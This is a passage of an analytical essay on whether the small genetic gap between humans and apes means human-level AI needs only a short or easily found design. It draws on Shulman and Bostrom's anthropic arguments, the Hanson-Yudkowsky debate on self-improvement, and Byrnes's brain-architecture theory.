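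Deutsch could answer that the new idea doesn't depend on the ape's other abilities, so nobody has to build the ape first. He may be right, but the size of the genetic difference isn't evidence for it. Suppose the crucial change was to use the brain's routine for planning movements to plan sentences as well. That instruction is short because the routine already exists. Anyone without the routine would have to write it first, and the genetic difference doesn't include its length.

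An engineer could probably leave out much of the ape's biology. Adam Marblestone, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that much of the genome goes towards making a cell that can get energy, recycle waste and copy itself. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that computers run on electricity, so their builders needn't reinvent the chemistry that supplies a cell with energy. Specifying the part of the ape that matters for intelligence may therefore take far less than 78 megabytes, but nobody knows which part it is.

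### What reads the genome

A genetic change has an effect only through the cells that interpret it. Here is a toy program that doubles a word several times and prints the result:

```
word = "ape "
rounds = 5
repeat rounds times: word = word + word
print word
```

And here is one that stores the same number but never uses it:

```
word = "ape "
rounds = 5
print word
```

In binary, 5 is 101 and 7 is 111, so flipping one digit turns 5 into 7. The first program then prints 128 copies of the word instead of 32. The second prints one copy, as before. In a program that used the number to pick an item from a list of six, the same edit would cause a crash. The edit takes about the same number of bits to specify in each program, and its effects differ only because the surrounding code is different.

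Sapolsky's extra rounds of cell division are an edit to the first kind of program. The human genes that researchers have put into mice edit a somewhat different program from the one they evolved in, which may be one reason their effects were modest. This mismatch matters less between humans and chimpanzees. In the experiments by Whalen and colleagues, the same switches worked in almost the same way in cells of both species, so a list of DNA differences probably leaves out little of what separates the two embryos.

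An engineer working with computers has no embryo to read the genome. The genome encodes the molecules that translate DNA into protein, but a cell must already have those molecules to make more of them. Similarly, some compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, are written in their own language, so their source code is useless without a running copy. Every cell since the origin of life has inherited working translation molecules from another cell.

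The length of a description depends on its language. By a standard theorem, switching languages lengthens the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates from the old language to the new one. That amount is negligible for very long descriptions, but for a 25,000-bit genetic list it could be most of the total, because the translator would have to reproduce whatever the embryo does with those bits. Engineers could use a design unrelated to embryos, but then the genetic list gives no estimate of how long their design has to be.

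### Short answers that are hard to find

A random password of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so a 100-bit password, which fits into 13 bytes, has about 10^30. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth. If each had made one blind guess, together they could have searched the possible values of a password of about 100 to 133 bits. That is enough for three or four specific substitutions at 33 bits each.

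Evolution did better than this because partial progress usually helps. Someone who learns after each digit whether it was right needs at most 100 guesses for the same password. The early human population was large enough for evolution to work this way on single DNA letters. If 10,000 children were born in each of 260,000 generations, with 100 new mutations each, every possible substitution would have arisen about 28 times. But the chance that even one of these children would have been born with two particular new substitutions together is about one in three million. A change that needed both would have required one of them to spread first, by chance or because it was useful alone. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning provides another way around the problem by filling in the missing parts.

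Many different changes may also have worked equally well. If one candidate in a thousand works, a blind search takes about a thousand tries, whether each candidate takes 20 bits to describe or 20,000. The difficulty of a search depends on how rare the good answers are and whether near misses can be recognized as close, and neither can be inferred from the length of the answer.

Human inventors face the same problem. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" which nobody has found yet. He answers the obvious objection that somebody would have found such a simple and immensely valuable idea by now. He points out that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work to discover, that the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, had remained open despite a million-dollar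 prize, and that suitcases went without wheels for a long time. These examples support his answer, but they also count against Deutsch's inference, as Deutsch partly concedes when he says that the missing idea will have to be one of the best ever.

### The argument from time

The length of a description doesn't measure how hard it was to find, so some people look at how long evolution took instead. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. The human lineage separated from the chimpanzee's about 6.5 million years ago, so it has been separate for little more than one per cent of that time. Measured in generations, the share is about a quarter of one per cent, using Worden's figure of 100 million generations of animals with complex brains. If time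 is a fair measure of difficulty, the step from ape to human was easy compared with evolving an ape.

The same comparison is more extreme when measured in computation. Shulman and Bostrom consider what it would take to evolve intelligence again in simulation. They allow for about 10^25 neurons alive at once across all animals, over a billion years. Before farming, there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in total. For someone who already had a simulated ape, simulating that many neurons for 6.5 million years would take about a billionth of the computation needed for the whole history.

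The time evolution took is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because selection seldom favored greater intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom mention several drawbacks: the energy a larger brain uses, slower growth, and the risk in a deadly environment that an animal dies before its learning becomes useful. Much of selection acted on contests between parasites and immune systems. Apes may therefore have taken a long time to evolve only because greater intelligence was rarely a net advantage, and the last step may have been quick only because it became one in a single lineage.

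The evidence is also biased, because only beings who evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two scenarios. In "Non-hard Intelligence", evolution can reach human-level intelligence through small improvements, and it does so on most planets with life. In "Hard Intelligence", this takes so much luck that only one planet with life in 10^1000 succeeds. In either scenario, those who ask will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. The same applies to the step from ape to human. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans had just as long and didn't take it, and only descendants of the lineage that did can ask how hard it was.

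Philosophers have not settled how to correct for this. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand will exist, each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you had been picked at random from everyone who exists. You would certainly be in one of those rooms if there were ten people, but would have a 1% chance if there were a thousand, so ten people is 100 times as likely. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes a thousand people 100 times as likely before you consider your room number, which cancels the other effect and leaves the odds even.

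Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption makes Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times likelier. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from almost no biological evidence may seem objectionable. The self-sampling assumption doesn't raise its probability this way, so the evidence has to come from facts that could have been otherwise, such as abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses, crows and elephants all became clever separately from our ancestors. A crow named Betty, for example, bent a straight wire into a hook without any training and used it to pull up a bucket of food. Once our wormlike common ancestor existed, clever animals don't seem to have required extraordinary luck to evolve.

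This evidence points to the opposite conclusion from the one people draw from how long human intelligence took to evolve. In a slide presentation, Shulman lists three readings of it: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to ours may be the hard one, or the common ancestor may by luck have had a kind of brain that was easy to extend. No other animal has reached our level independently, which fits a hard last step. But the first species to get there may prevent others from following, and humans have already driven many species to extinction. Neanderthals are a partial exception, because they evolved their large brains separately from us, though from an ancestor already well past the apes.

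The speed of the last step can still be evidence about whether it took extreme luck. If a step is so unlikely that it would normally never happen, then in the rare cases where it does, it is about equally likely to come at any point in the time available. If apes had a billion years in which to take such a step, the odds of finishing within the first 6.5 million would be about one in 150, so the short interval would be good evidence against extreme luck. If ape lineages typically last 20 million years, the odds would be one in three and the evidence weak. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how long the opportunity lasted, which nobody knows.

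### Returns to better brain design

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue about how quickly an AI could improve itself. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where each neutron causes the release of *k* new ones on average. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out, and if it is well above one, the pile explodes. For AI, *k* corresponds to how much further improvement each improvement in intelligence makes possible.

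His evidence is that our ancestors didn't need exponentially more selection for each gain in intelligence, since the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this argument "incredibly oversimplified" but says a slightly more careful analysis leads to roughly the same conclusion. He also argues that human inventions such as farming and science have compounded even though people couldn't enlarge their brains or rewrite their brains' algorithms, and that an AI could do both. But intervals between fossil species are a crude measure of selection. The two changes are also hard to compare because the later one began with a more capable ancestor and, if the cultural view is right, a larger stock of knowledge that made further learning more useful.

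Yudkowsky also gives the opposing argument, that most search spaces are exponentially vast and the easy finds run out first. If investing *w* units of work returned only the natural logarithm of *w*, an AI that invested 1,000 units would gain 6.908. Reinvesting that gain along with the original 1,000 would return 6.915, so the improvement would stall almost at once. The genetic evidence isn't enough to settle which argument is right, because it covers only what evolution found, not what it would have found next.

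The economist Robin Hanson disagrees with Yudkowsky about what makes a new design effective. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection of their 2008 blog posts, he cites Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computer tools to develop better computer tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without dominating anything. Hanson argues that this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

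A short genetic description is compatible with this. The forum estimate of 25,000 bits allows for about 750 separate changes, each of which arose by its own mutation and spread through the population separately. Those three kilobytes could encode a single clever program or hundreds of unrelated small adjustments. The experiments described earlier fit the second possibility better, since the human changes affect cell division, synapses and the pace of growth, and none of them does much by itself in a mouse.

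Hanson also thinks a lead is easier to keep when others can't copy it. Our ancestors' useful genes couldn't pass to chimpanzees, whereas farming and industry spread partly by imitation, and he expects AI innovations to leak the same way. Yudkowsky thinks improvements to the brain's design are a different case, because people can't adopt a better cortex the way they adopt a tool. Vinding and Pope, who credit culture with most of the human advance, doubt that an AI could repeat that advance.

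### A simple learner with built-in drives

Some writers start instead from the size of the whole genome, a limit that applies to chimpanzees too. Patel told Marblestone that the human genome is three gigabytes, of which only a small fraction concerns the brain. (Three billion letters take about 750 megabytes, so he seems to have counted a byte per letter.) The genome is far too small to list the brain's 100 trillion connections, so most of them must come from growth rules and learning.

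Marblestone and Byrnes divide the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a much smaller Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and the cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain according to *Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online series by Byrnes. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, holds innate reflexes and produces the rewards that determine what the Learning Subsystem learns. Patel says that a reward function can be a single line of computer code, and that a thousand such lines take up little room.

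The difficulty is how fixed rules could reward things that our ancestors never encountered. Marblestone explains Byrnes's answer with the example of a spider. An innate circuit makes us flinch when something small, dark and fast moves towards the body. Another group of neurons, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, learns to predict the flinch from current activity in the cortex. Since the cortex has concepts for spiders, the predictor comes to respond to a picture of a spider, or to somebody saying there is one on your back. The genome only has to specify the simple trigger and the predictor, because the brain learns these associations.

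Some evidence supports the division. In the Asterisk essay *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Marblestone cites a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types. We would expect this if those regions need many specially wired circuits while the cortex repeats a few patterns. But a count of cell types is an indirect measure of genetic information, and Marblestone says the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated.

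On this view, the step from ape to human could be short because apes already had the learning system. Marblestone compares the step to building a neural network with eight layers instead of six, perhaps with some adjustment to the rewards. He leans towards thinking that the ape cortex already had the potential, and that social instincts and language made the cortex worth expanding. This would fit the finding that toddlers copy others better than apes do. However, the genetic evidence for altered rewards is thin, partly because most experiments on human-specific DNA have used cortical cells and would have missed changes in the hypothalamus.

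Byrnes draws the boldest conclusions for AI. He notes that the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, that the whole brain design has to fit into a small genome, and that humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one design. He expects researchers to find a comparable algorithm that could be trained to human level on a single gaming computer's graphics processor. He thinks that once the algorithm began to look impressive, reaching superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less. He predicted that large language models would never reach superintelligence.

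The genome is too large to force these conclusions. At 50 bytes per line, the 78 megabytes that seem to matter would hold one and a half million lines of code. Even if most of that serves the rest of the body, there is room for either a simple learner with a thousand lines of rewards or a brain full of special-purpose machinery. Tooby (2023), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, argues for special-purpose machinery, writing that evolution packed the human mind with "immensely powerful tricks, hacks, and heuristics", and wants AI researchers to work out what those evolved programs are. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes this disagreement between evolved modules and a universal learner, and traces the universal-learner view to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform structure. That discovery supports Byrnes more directly than the size of the genome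 does. But his estimate of the remaining research also requires the algorithm to be easy to improve once someone has it, which doesn't follow from the algorithm being short.

AI has not gained abilities in the order that evolution produced them. The critic who said that nobody knows how to build a chimpanzee also noted that computers were already good at chess and difficult calculations but failed at things that are trivial for a dog. Language models have since become strong at mathematics, while robots still lag behind in everyday physical skill. Engineers have therefore reproduced some of the abilities that separate us from apes without first building an ape. But language models learned mathematics from text written by people, whose brains are ape brains with human additions. We therefore can't infer from their success how many of an ape's abilities a system would need to develop mathematics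 without human examples.
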